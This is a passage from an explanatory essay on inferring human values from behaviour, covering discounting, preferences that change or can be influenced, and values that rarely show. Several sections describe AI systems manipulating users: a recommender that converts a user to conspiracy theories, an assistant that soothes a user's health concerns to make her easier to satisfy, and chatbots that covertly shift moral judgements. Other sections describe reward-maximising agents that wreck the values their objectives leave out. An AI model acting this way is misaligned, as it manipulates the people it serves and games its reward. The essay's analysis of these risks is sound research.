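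Peysakhovich explains such behaviour with an impulsive system and a reflective system, much as Kleinberg and colleagues explain scrolling. A dieter chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. Her impulsive system values the donut at 1 and the smoothie at 0, while her reflective system values them at −1 and 1. Resisting the donut takes effort, which reduces the smoothie's value to her by $\psi$. The smoothie is then worth $1-\psi$ and the donut −1, so she takes the smoothie if $\psi$ is below 2. If she orders today for tomorrow, resisting is easier, because the impulsive system discounts later rewards more heavily. With discount factors of 0.6 for the impulsive system and 0.99 for the reflective one, she orders the smoothie whenever $\psi$ is below 3.3. At $\psi = 3$ she eats donuts on the spot but orders smoothies in advance. An agent that saw only what she ate on the spot would conclude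 that she prefers donuts.

In a simulation, Peysakhovich placed such dieters on a grid with a donut in one square and a smoothie in another. Dieters who started near the donut ate it, while others took a detour around it to reach the smoothie. An IRL algorithm that assumed rational choice inferred that the dieters liked donuts, even with plenty of data and the correct discount factors. An assistant that relied on this inference would offer donuts to people who would be better off with nothing. An algorithm with the correct two-system model correctly inferred that only the impulsive system liked donuts. But a version that assumed the impulsive system doesn't anticipate later self-control gave the wrong answer for dieters whose impulsive system did.

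A commuter who walks the long way to the station to avoid the pastry stall gives an agent similar evidence. An agent that already assumes people sometimes protect themselves from temptation can learn a good deal from the detour. But the detour doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because a planner that ignores rewards can produce detours too.

### One person for a year or many people for a day

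Most available data doesn't follow anyone for long enough to show a plan. In a follow-up to Steinhardt's post on latent variables, Steinhardt and Evans use economists' distinction between *panel data*, which follow the same people over time, and *repeated cross-sections*, which are snapshots of different people at each date. Internet services hold enormous numbers of snapshots, but records of everything a person does for a year are rare.

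Election polls that ask different people each time can measure changes in overall support, but not how many voters switched sides. Suppose Hillary Clinton gives a speech and her support against Donald Trump rises by 2 percentage points. Perhaps 2 per cent of voters switched from Trump to Clinton, or perhaps 6 per cent switched to her and 4 per cent switched to him. A panel survey could distinguish these cases because it asks the same people each time.

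Snapshots of people's plans are ambiguous in the same way. If half the students in a hall of residence are studying one evening and the other half are watching films, only half of them may care about their exams, or they may all care but have exams on different dates. Information such as each student's age and course would help, though Steinhardt and Evans doubt that it would be enough.

Some companies have years of data about individuals, but mostly about what they do online. A log might show a student reading course notes and Wikipedia on most days, but not her taking the exam, passing it and getting an internship as a result. Without those later events, an agent might conclude that she likes reading Wikipedia. The log might also show her resetting her password every few weeks, and an agent that didn't model forgetting could infer that she wanted to. Videos and history books cover more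 of life, but they don't list people's actions. If a video shows someone attacking a pilot, who hits back by reflex, the agent needs an assumption about whether hitting back reflects the pilot's values.

Shah, introducing Steinhardt and Evans's argument, notes that having only short-term data for each person would not be a problem if the agent had her entire policy. The policy would include what the student does on the eve of the exam, on the day and after passing, so the agent could simulate the months that nobody recorded. But no real agent has anyone's complete policy, and nobody can estimate how she behaves after an exam from evenings when she was studying for it. This lack of long-term data is a different problem from partial identifiability, which remains even when the policy is complete.

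### Ninety-nine dull days

Even a complete record can lead an agent to the wrong conclusion. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 per cent of days.

A common way to compare such models is the log score, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to what actually happened. Scores closer to zero are better. If the "enjoys boring tasks" model gives a probability of 0.99 to each dull day and 0.01 to what she does on the last day, it scores

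$$99 \ln 0.99 + \ln 0.01 \approx -1.0 - 4.6 = -5.6$$

A model that correctly represents her goal can predict day 100, but it is also scored on the other 99 days. If it overestimates how often she takes days off, its score falls a little each day. It scores worse than the other model's −5.6 if the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to what she actually does is below $e^{-0.056}$, or about 0.946. At 0.94 it scores −6.2, and an agent that began with equal confidence in the two models would favour the wrong one by about 1.8 to 1. A longer record can make this worse. After ten such projects, with the same errors each time, the odds would be about 350 to 1.

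The wrong model would make wrong predictions if circumstances changed. If a shortcut to the goal appeared on day 50, the model would predict that she would carry on with the boring task.

One objection is that real behaviour contains finer details, which a model could predict better if it understood the person's goal. For example, someone studying for an exam reads the chapters it covers and does practice questions as the date approaches, which would be odd if she were reading for fun. Steinhardt and Evans find this objection reasonable, but they point to a precedent in language modelling. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, yet models with built-in trees predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as a simple sequence. This precedent carries less weight now that large neural networks can follow the structure of long texts without built-in trees,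 although those networks learn from far more text than one person's life could supply.

Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the person's goals. If day 100 counted as much as the other 99 days together, the agent would easily reject the "enjoys boring tasks" model. But to know that day 100 should count for more, the agent must already have some idea of what she is trying to achieve.

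### Putting off a paper

A person's record can also mislead because of how she weighs the present against the future. Exponential discounting reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for each day of delay. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward $t$ days away counts for $1/(1+kt)$ of its full value, with a larger $k$ giving steeper discounting. If $k = 1$, the first day of delay halves the reward's value, but the tenth day reduces the remaining value by only about 9 per cent. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite extensive behavioural research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better than exponential discounting does.

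Steinhardt and Evans illustrate the difference with Alice, who has nine days to write a tedious paper. Each day she either works, for a reward of −1, or relaxes. She gets a reward $R$ for finishing, minus a tiny amount for each day she delays. She relaxes for eight days and writes the paper on the ninth.

An exponential discounter wouldn't do this except by chance. For her, postponing the whole plan by a day multiplies its value by the discount factor, so if the paper is worth writing, she does best to write it now. A hyperbolic discounter can behave as Alice does. Suppose $k = 1$ and the paper brings a reward of 2.4 the day after she writes it. If we ignore the tiny penalty for delay, writing it today is worth $-1 + 2.4/2 = 0.2$, and writing it tomorrow is worth $-1/2 + 2.4/3 = 0.3$, so she waits. She makes the same calculation each morning and keeps waiting. On the ninth day she has to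 choose between 0.2 and nothing, so she writes the paper.

Steinhardt and Evans gave this record to two algorithms that had to infer $R$. The first modelled Alice as choosing optimally apart from softmax noise of unknown strength. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to her caring less about the paper than about avoiding the work. When she finished the paper, it attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of $R$ after nine days was almost the same as at the start. The second algorithm allowed for hyperbolic discounting at an unknown rate, and never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

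Because of the first algorithm's temporary mistake, an assistant that used it might have cancelled Alice's reminders on day seven. The gap between the algorithms would be larger with a longer deadline, since the first algorithm's mistake would have more days to grow. This is one invented case, chosen to suit the second algorithm, but most people will recognise the situation.

### When discounting hides the best policy

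An agent that knows exactly how someone discounts may still be unable to tell what is best for her. In an example from Skalse and Abate, a woman can buy a gym membership, which is worth −1 to her. She can then exercise, which is worth −16, and later enjoy the benefits, which are worth 30. She discounts hyperbolically with $k = 1$. Before she buys the membership, the plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$, more than the 0 she gets by going home. Once she has bought it, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so she would rather go home.

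Her behaviour depends on how she deals with this reversal. If she is *resolute*, she sticks to her plan and exercises. If she is *naive*, she buys the membership expecting to use it, then goes home. If she is *sophisticated*, she foresees that she won't use it and doesn't buy it. Her values are the same in all three cases. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

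Skalse and Abate constructed a softmax version of each type and asked what an agent could learn from the person's complete policy. Suppose the agent wants to find the best policy for her under exponential discounting, so that its plans don't reverse. They prove that, in almost any environment with a limited number of steps, for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different best policies. The proof requires only that she and the agent give different weights to a reward one step away. If those weights are the same but she doesn't discount exponentially, the same problem arises in some environments.

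The gym example can show how this happens. Both women in the table are naive, discount hyperbolically with $k = 1$, and choose by softmax with a strength of 1.

| | Hates exercise, loves the benefits | Likes buying a membership, gets no benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward from the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| How often she buys | 73% | 73% |
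| How often she then exercises | 27% | 27% |
| Best plan at a discount factor of 0.9 | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

An agent that helped the first woman get to the gym would do her a great favour but would only annoy the second. It can't distinguish the two women by their behaviour in this environment, even though it knows how they discount. It could avoid the problem by discounting as they do, but then it would also copy the plan to buy a membership and not use it.

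When a person discounts exponentially, the agent can simply adopt her discount factor. A hyperbolic discounter disagrees with herself over time, so the agent has to decide which of her judgements to follow. According to Peysakhovich, one advantage of the two-system model is that it gives a consistent standard of what is good for someone, provided that her reflective system's rewards are her true ones.

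### Foresight that varies from moment to moment

People also differ in how far ahead they look, and the same person may plan her career over decades and her lunch over minutes. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, presented a method that allows for this by learning one reward function and several policies. Each policy adds up the rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for the rewards after that. The method then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation.

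The researchers tested it on recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. The table gives the share of moments in held-out test episodes when each model's top prediction matched the person's action.

| | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Mix of foresight fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
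| Mix of foresight varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation without a reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The second and third models use the same policies, so the difference of 3 or 4 percentage points between them comes from letting foresight vary within an episode. Imitation still predicted best, as expected of a method trained directly to match people's actions.

The new method predicted behaviour better than the standard one, but the values it inferred weren't very different. The two methods' reward functions had a correlation of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, not much below the correlation between repeated runs of the new method. Since nobody knows the participants' real reward functions, the experiment can't show which estimate was more accurate. The tasks also lasted only seconds, with foresight of at most 4.8 seconds in the overtaking task, so we don't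 know whether the approach would work for plans that take months.

### People who are still finding out what they like

In the cases so far, the person knew what she valued, even when she failed to act on it, but over a long record she may still be learning what she values. Someone who has just joined a film service might try several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers best, so her early choices would be a poor guide to her tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences from her choices alone, without seeing the rewards she learns from.

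The answer depends on how she learns. Suppose first that her average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero, which researchers call having *no regret*. The observer can then learn what she likes best by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. Over any number of choices, the total shortfall of these guesses is at most 1 more than her own total shortfall. But no method can guarantee to learn how she compares the other options, because someone who ends up watching only thrillers may not reveal how she ranks other genres.

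An observer can learn more if her choices approach softmax behaviour, because she then keeps choosing the other options now and then. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse a simple method that counts all her past choices. If she has chosen option $a$ $N(a)$ times and option $b$ $N(b)$ times, the estimated difference in reward is

$$R(a) - R(b) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{N(a)}{N(b)}$$

They prove that if her own estimates improve fast enough, the average error shrinks towards zero as the record grows. The early exploration stays in the counts but makes up an ever smaller share of them.

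This can take a long time. Suppose the viewer splits her first 100 films equally between thrillers, dramas and musicals. After that she knows her tastes and chooses thrillers 70 per cent of the time, dramas 20 per cent and musicals 10 per cent. With $\beta = 1$, thrillers are worth $\ln 3.5$, or about 1.25, more to her than dramas.

| Films watched | Estimated advantage of thrillers over dramas |
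|---|---|
| 100 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 1.13 |
| 10,000 | 1.24 |

At two films a week, the first thousand would take her almost ten years. The guarantee is also weaker for options she rarely chooses, which is a problem for values that seldom show in behaviour. And the observer has to know $\beta$, as in ordinary IRL.

The softmax assumption doesn't explain why she explores. Rawat and Rust say that a fuller model of learning by doing would need a state that includes her current beliefs about how rewarding each option is. An unfamiliar film could then be worth watching for what she would learn about her own tastes. Such a model would be more realistic, but her changing beliefs would be one more thing the observer can't see.

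### When the values themselves change

The viewer's tastes were fixed, and she only had to discover them. A person's values can also change, and discovery and change may look the same in a record. If the commuter walks to work on 20 per cent of mornings for five years and on 80 per cent for the next five, she may have discovered that she likes walking, or she may have come to like it. An agent that pooled all ten years would see her walk half the time and conclude that she was indifferent, which was never true. Giving more weight to recent years would help. Some recent tests of language models use records in which the user's preferences change. But if the commuter began the second five years by asking an assistant to get her walking, the agent also needs to know how much of the change the assistant caused.

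*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover people whose preferences change. At each step the person has a cognitive state $\theta_t$, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions and determines her current reward function. An AI's action can change both the state of the world and $\theta_t$. The same event can then be good under one of her reward functions and bad under another, so it may be unclear which policy is best.

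In one example, a woman with health problems asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order a burger. If the assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, it may have learned to soothe her health worries because that makes her easier to satisfy. She ends up content with an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the original request.

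In a second example, a system can show a man conspiracy theories or do nothing. He hates the idea at first, so showing him the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a believer, and after that each one scores 100. Doing nothing scores 0. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur breaks even after two steps, so its best policy over any longer period is to convert him.

Shortening the system's planning horizon can remove this incentive, but it creates others. A system optimized only for the next click is rewarded for showing clickbait, because its objective leaves out the user's later loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

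They also compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement the system should try to satisfy.

| Standard for judging the AI's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| What the person thinks at each moment | Making her easier to please can pay off |
| What she thinks at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| What she thought at the start | It can lock in her old values |
| What she would have thought without the AI | It can't count improvements that the AI helped her make |
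| What she thinks at each moment, if the AI leaves the course of her values unchanged | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Her reaction to the next step only | It can still favour clickbait, and the AI is less capable |
| One chosen set of values, such as those she would hold on reflection | Somebody has to choose them |
| Every version of her must find the result at least as good as inaction | Sometimes only inaction qualifies |

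Carroll and colleagues suggest that current methods already use some of these standards without anyone having chosen them. Recommender systems usually count clicks as they happen, which resembles judging by each moment. Training chatbots on people's ratings resembles judging by the end, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

Mathematics alone can't determine which standard is right. If the example used music lessons that a boy hates at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories, the numbers could be exactly the same, but many people would approve of the influence. An agent could know every reward function the boy might have, and how each action would change which one he has, and still not know whether the lessons were good for him. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people who haven't solved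 this problem still manage to help friends whose values change.

### Evidence that assistants change their users

Experiments from 2026 suggest that the problem already arises in practice. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had wanted it at first. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with an AI shifted participants' preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

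An agent that watched these people afterwards would see them choosing AI more often. If it concluded that they had wanted this all along, it would be treating its own effect on them as evidence of their original preferences. It might then encourage more such conversations, which could strengthen the preference further.

Chatbots can also change people's moral judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the ratings it had tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and to 6.8 at the follow-up. For 26 of them, it had also tried to raise ratings,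 which rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of acts paired with a neutral chatbot barely changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants didn't notice the persuasion.

The study was small, and its design always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this drift as the explanation. The chatbot had been instructed to persuade, so the result shows that a short conversation can shift moral judgements, but it doesn't show whether ordinary assistants do this.

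### Limiting an assistant's influence

One response is to limit how much an assistant may change its user. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing how a person's preferences develop under the assistant's policy with how they would have developed under a baseline policy. The system would have to keep the total difference below one limit and the speed of change below another. If nobody can observe the preferences, the system could compare what the person would do in a fixed situation under each policy. For instance, if the commuter would walk on 60 per cent of dry mornings without the assistant and on 75 per cent with it, the difference is 15 percentage points.

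The baseline is hard to measure, because nobody sees how the commuter would have behaved without the assistant. A record from before she started using it would help at first but become less relevant each year. Comparing actions also brings back the original problem, since an assistant can change how often she walks by telling her about a new footpath, without changing her values.

Preventing all change would not be good either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that holding people to their current values may keep them from the experiences through which values often develop. It also argues that a better-aligned assistant may have more influence, because people are more likely to trust it. A strict limit on that influence would make it harder for the assistant to manipulate Bob, but it might also stop the assistant from helping him lose his taste for cigarettes.

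## Values with many facets, some of which rarely show

Even a long record contains much more evidence about some of a person's values than about others. Ten years of the commuter's life might include 10,000 meals and only two occasions when a friend badly needed her help. To serve all her values, an agent has to learn a separate weight for each facet, such as comfort, health or loyalty, and it will learn some far sooner than others.

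The agent can treat the value of option $a$ as a weighted sum, $\sum_i w_i f_i(a)$, as with the features of a taxi route. Here $f_i(a)$ is how much of facet $i$ the option provides, and $w_i$ is how much she cares about that facet. A choice is evidence about a weight only if her options differ in that facet. Ordering soup instead of salad may show how much she cares about comfort, but it gives no evidence about how much she values loyalty, because neither choice would let anyone down.

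### Rare, late and missing occasions

The agent learns about the commuter's loyalty slowly because serious tests of it are rare. Perhaps once in five years a friend needs somewhere to live for three months, or an employer offers the commuter a promotion at a colleague's expense. The agent would learn something from each test, but it has to wait for them to happen.

Her concern for a comfortable old age takes a long time to learn for a different reason. She decides every month how much to pay into her pension, so the agent sees many choices, but the outcome comes late. Her payments depend on her discount factor and her beliefs about retirement as well as on her values, and the regret or relief that could help separate these may be 40 years away. An agent could try to predict late outcomes from early signals, but it would need to learn to do so from people whose outcomes it already knows.

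Some occasions that would reveal a person's values never arise. Many people care a great deal about their brothers, but few ever have to decide whether to give one a kidney. Waiting longer doesn't help then, so the agent needs some other kind of evidence.

### How quickly each weight becomes clear

If the commuter chooses by softmax, a standard result from statistics gives the typical error in a weight that the agent estimates from $n_i$ occasions:

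$$\text{error in } w_i \approx \frac{1}{\beta\, x \sqrt{p(1-p)\, n_i}}$$

Here $x$ is how much the two options differ in the facet, $p$ is the probability that she picks the one with more of it, and $\beta$ is the softmax strength. If $x$ and $\beta$ are 1 and she is equally likely to pick either option, so that $p$ is 0.5, the error is $2/\sqrt{n_i}$. Halving the error takes four times as many occasions.

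Suppose she makes about 1,000 food choices a year that bear on comfort, and faces one test of loyalty every five years.

| Time observed | Food choices | Error in the weight of comfort | Tests of loyalty | Error in the weight of loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 20 | 0.45 | 0 | No estimate |
| 5 years | 5,000 | 0.03 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 years | 20,000 | 0.01 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 years | 100,000 | 0.006 | 20 | 0.45 |

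An agent can learn how much a person values comfort from a week of her food choices as precisely as it could learn how much she values loyalty from a century of tests. The formula is only approximate when there are few occasions. After a single test, the agent knows only whether she helped, so its estimate still comes mostly from its prior.

This comparison assumes that the facets are independent, so what she eats reveals nothing about her loyalty. It also assumes that every occasion is equally informative, that her weights stay the same for a century, and that the agent knows $\beta$.

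Some tests of loyalty are probably much more informative than a food choice. If taking in a friend provides ten units of loyalty and requires a sacrifice about equal to what that loyalty is worth to her, one such test gives an error of 0.2, the same as 100 food choices. The agent learns this much only when the decision is close. If the sacrifice is small enough that she would help 99 times in 100, the test is only as informative as about four food choices.

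### Traces in everyday behaviour

The assumption that the facets are independent is also doubtful. If people who are loyal in a crisis also remember birthdays and keep small promises, an agent could learn about loyalty from everyday behaviour. Psychologists have looked for such links by comparing people's answers to questionnaires about their values with what they do.

Some values are much easier to see than others. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found that tradition and stimulation (the desire for novelty and excitement) relate strongly to the behaviours that express them, while hedonism and power relate moderately to theirs. Benevolence, which means caring for the people close to you and is the nearest of these values to loyalty, relates only marginally.

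In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) asked 703 people in Poland how often they had done each of 209 everyday things in the past year, none of them chosen for a connection to values. About two weeks later they measured 19 values. Most of the correlations were weak. On a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, cooking a meal correlated at 0.04 with caring for close friends and family and at 0.06 with being dependable to them. The ten acts most closely linked to dependability were all things that people who valued it did slightly less often, such as having a hangover (−0.16) or trading stocks and bonds (−0.15). Listening to religious programmes correlated more strongly with tradition, at 0.37. An agent could learn quite a lot from this about someone's attachment to tradition, but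 a year without hangovers would be very weak evidence that she would stand by a friend.

Combinations of acts correlate more strongly with values than single acts do. When Skimina and colleagues combined the ten acts most closely linked to each value, the correlation averaged 0.37, or 0.32 after they controlled for age and gender. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation between people. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because they picked the ten acts and measured the combined correlation in the same data. But questionnaires measure values imperfectly, so behaviour may be more strongly linked to the underlying values than to questionnaire scores.

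Adding more acts would help less than the square-root rule suggests, because everyday acts share causes other than values, such as income and free time. If every act correlates at 0.15 with a value and with each of the other acts, ten acts together correlate with the value at 0.31 and a hundred at 0.38, and adding more cannot raise the correlation above 0.39.

Skimina and colleagues explain the weak links by distinguishing what matters to a person in general from what matters to her at a given moment. Someone who values benevolence doesn't act on it all day, but she is quick to notice when a situation calls for it. If that is right, the agent needs to find the moments when loyalty was at stake, which can look as ordinary from outside as cooking soup for a sick friend. In a second study, the researchers asked 374 people seven times a day for a week what they had just been doing and how important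 each of nine values had been to them while they did it. An agent that occasionally asked such questions could distinguish cooking for a sick friend from ordinary cooking.

For the values that matter most to someone, the link with behaviour may also be stronger than the weak averages suggest. Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, proposed that a value is more closely related to behaviour among people who consider it important. Lake, Sneddon and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, found this pattern among more than 2,000 Australian adults, even for behaviour measured one or two years after the values. So if loyalty is one of the commuter's most important values, the agent has a better chance of noticing it.

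### Serving only the facets that show

An agent could act on the weights it has learned and ignore the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which this makes a person worse off. In the model, the person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only $J < L$ of them. She always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are scarce, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.

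Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to increase only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each.

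| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | The system's objective | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the designers get what they hoped for, because revenue is scarce and well-being is plentiful. After the second row, the objective keeps rising while utility falls, and by the last row the designers would have been better off without the system.

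Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent's changes settle at some final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the agent could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise its objective. The lowest possible level may be tolerable, so this isn't always a disaster.

A second theorem states exactly when it is one. Let $U(s)$ be the person's utility in state $s$, and let $C(s) \le 0$ mean that resources allow that state. The condition is that, for every utility level $u$, the set

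$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

is *compact*, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. If this holds, then for any continuous objective that omits an attribute and rises with those it includes, utility eventually drops to $u$ or lower, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The level $u$ can be as low as you like. If the condition fails, some incomplete objective avoids this result.

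Diminishing returns can satisfy the condition, because each further unit of comfort is worth less to the person while the loyalty she gives up for it is worth more. The condition would fail if comfort and loyalty used the same resources and she would always accept one unit of comfort for one unit of loyalty. An agent could then reduce her loyalty forever without making her worse off. In the table, utility never falls below 14.1 because no attribute can go below zero.

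For the commuter, the damage might take years to show. An agent that had learned only that she values comfort and health might fill her weekends with sleep and exercise and gradually stop suggesting visits to friends. By the time a friend was in trouble, the two might no longer be close enough for the friend to ask her for help.

The theorem applies to objectives that leave out an attribute entirely. Even a poor guess at the missing weight can avoid most of the harm. If the recommender's objective gave diversity and well-being half their true weight, maximising it would produce about 6.3 each of revenue and engagement quality and 3.2 each of diversity and well-being, for a total utility of 19.0 out of a possible 20. So an agent that knows loyalty matters can take it into account without waiting a century for a precise estimate.

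### Correcting the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some remedies work, under the compactness condition and some further assumptions about the shapes of $U$ and $C$. One is for the agent to keep every omitted attribute at its present level, so that any gain in its objective would be a real gain for the person. This is hard in practice because the agent would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has written down.

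Alternatively, the person can change the objective as she sees the results, much as a human keeps teaching the robot in an assistance game. This is guaranteed to help her only if the agent is *efficient*, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only when this frees resources for its objective. If the agent may be wasteful, the safest policy is to switch it off at once, because it could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone reacted. At each update, the person picks the attributes that currently matter most to her for the resources they use. Each step then leaves her better off, as long as the agent changes the world slowly relative to the time between updates. The recommender's designers would pick revenue and engagement quality at first, and stop when all four attributes had reached 5.

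Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result, which is that the process converges to the best possible state. At each step, the objective includes only the attributes that currently matter most and least relative to the resources they use, and the agent holds everything else constant.

Every version that relies on updates assumes the person can see how each attribute is doing. The commuter would complain about cold soup the same evening, but she might not notice for years that her friends had stopped calling. Her corrections would therefore come fastest for the facets the agent would learn quickly anyway.

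Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are more pessimistic about fixed objectives, both those learned from data and those that leave something out. They consider a very capable agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed score for outcomes. They argue that, under stated conditions, a safe objective for this agent would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what the person wants. A yes-or-no choice provides at most one bit, so a century of loyalty tests could provide at most 20 bits.

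Marklund and colleagues argue that the danger comes from competence. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network for a brain would just fall over, but a superintelligent one pursuing a random objective might rearrange the world to achieve it. They show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. An assistant that can only book restaurants needs to know very little about loyalty, but its ignorance matters more as it becomes able to change more of the commuter's life.

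### Inferring one value from another

An agent may not have to observe every value separately. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) starts from what he calls the *value generalisation problem*: people care about far more outcomes than they ever get to react to. For example, he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but nobody could have learned this from his behaviour, because he has never found one there.

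Statistics can solve part of the problem. Spotify predicts fairly well whether someone will like a band they have never heard, because it has data on many other listeners. This method works less well when the answer depends on someone's personal circumstances, and it fails for events that have never happened to anyone. Yet people can predict preferences even in these cases. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as his health.

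The inference works because people want many things as means to other things. In de Font-Reaulx's main example, Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu. He writes the value of an outcome $o$ as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is what the outcome is worth to her for its own sake. Each impact is the difference that $o$ makes, in her view, to some other outcome $x_i$. In its simple form this equals

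$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big[P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \text{not } o)\big]\,\big[V(x) - V(\text{not } x)\big]$$

Suppose avoiding flu is worth 10 to Miriam, and she thinks the vaccine would raise her chance of avoiding it from 90 to 96 per cent. The impact is $0.06 \times 10 = 0.6$. If a sore arm is worth −0.2 to her, vaccination is worth 0.4. If she learned that she was immune, vaccination would be worth −0.2 and she would skip it. An agent that knows all this can also predict her reaction to a nasal spray, even though she has never made a choice about one. If she believed the spray would give her a 98 per cent chance of avoiding flu, with no sore arm, it would be worth 0.8 to her.

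De Font-Reaulx argues that IRL tends to miss this structure. An algorithm that observes Miriam getting vaccinated may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. The agent in Christiano's saver example makes the same mistake and would go on collecting worthless dollars. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for a means can cause trouble. In its main example, reaching a goal gives the agent a large reward $M$ but makes it wait a very long time before it can try again. If the wait lasts 100 steps, pursuing the goal yields about $M/100$ per step. If the objective also gives $M/20$ per step for staying at the stage before the goal, the agent gets five times as much reward by staying there forever. An agent with such an objective might keep arranging vaccinations for Miriam long after they had stopped being useful.

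The criticism of IRL is partly too strong. If its model includes flu and the vaccine's effect on it, IRL can explain the vaccination by a dislike of flu. But potential shaping makes "likes being vaccinated" and "dislikes flu" fit the same behaviour, as it did for the two swimmers. The agent still needs a prior that favours the sensible explanation, or needs to observe a year when the vaccine doesn't work.

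A bigger limitation concerns values that aren't means to anything else. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's remark that if you keep asking a man why he wants something, you eventually reach an end for which he can give no further reason. In the formula, such ends appear in $r(o)$, and knowing the impacts doesn't help to find $r(o)$.

Loyalty may be a means, an end or both. Suppose one woman helps friends move house only because it makes them more likely to help her later. Her help raises that chance from 50 to 90 per cent, and their help would be worth 5 to her, so helping them is worth 2. Another woman expects nothing in return but values helping a friend at 2 for its own sake. The two are equally likely to turn up on moving day. Their behaviour differs only when a friend can never repay the favour, for example because he is about to emigrate for good. Helping him is worth 0 to the first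 woman and 2 to the second. An agent trying to learn whether loyalty is a basic value for someone therefore has to wait for an unusual occasion or find another source of evidence.

Value-to-value inference thus reduces the number of facets that the agent has to learn from behaviour, perhaps by a lot. For the basic facets that remain, the agent can sometimes rely on what people have in common. Almost everybody wants to avoid pain, which is why the scorpion example works even for a stranger. People probably differ more in how much they would give up for a friend, so a prior based on other people is less useful there.

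### Learning what a value means before learning its weight

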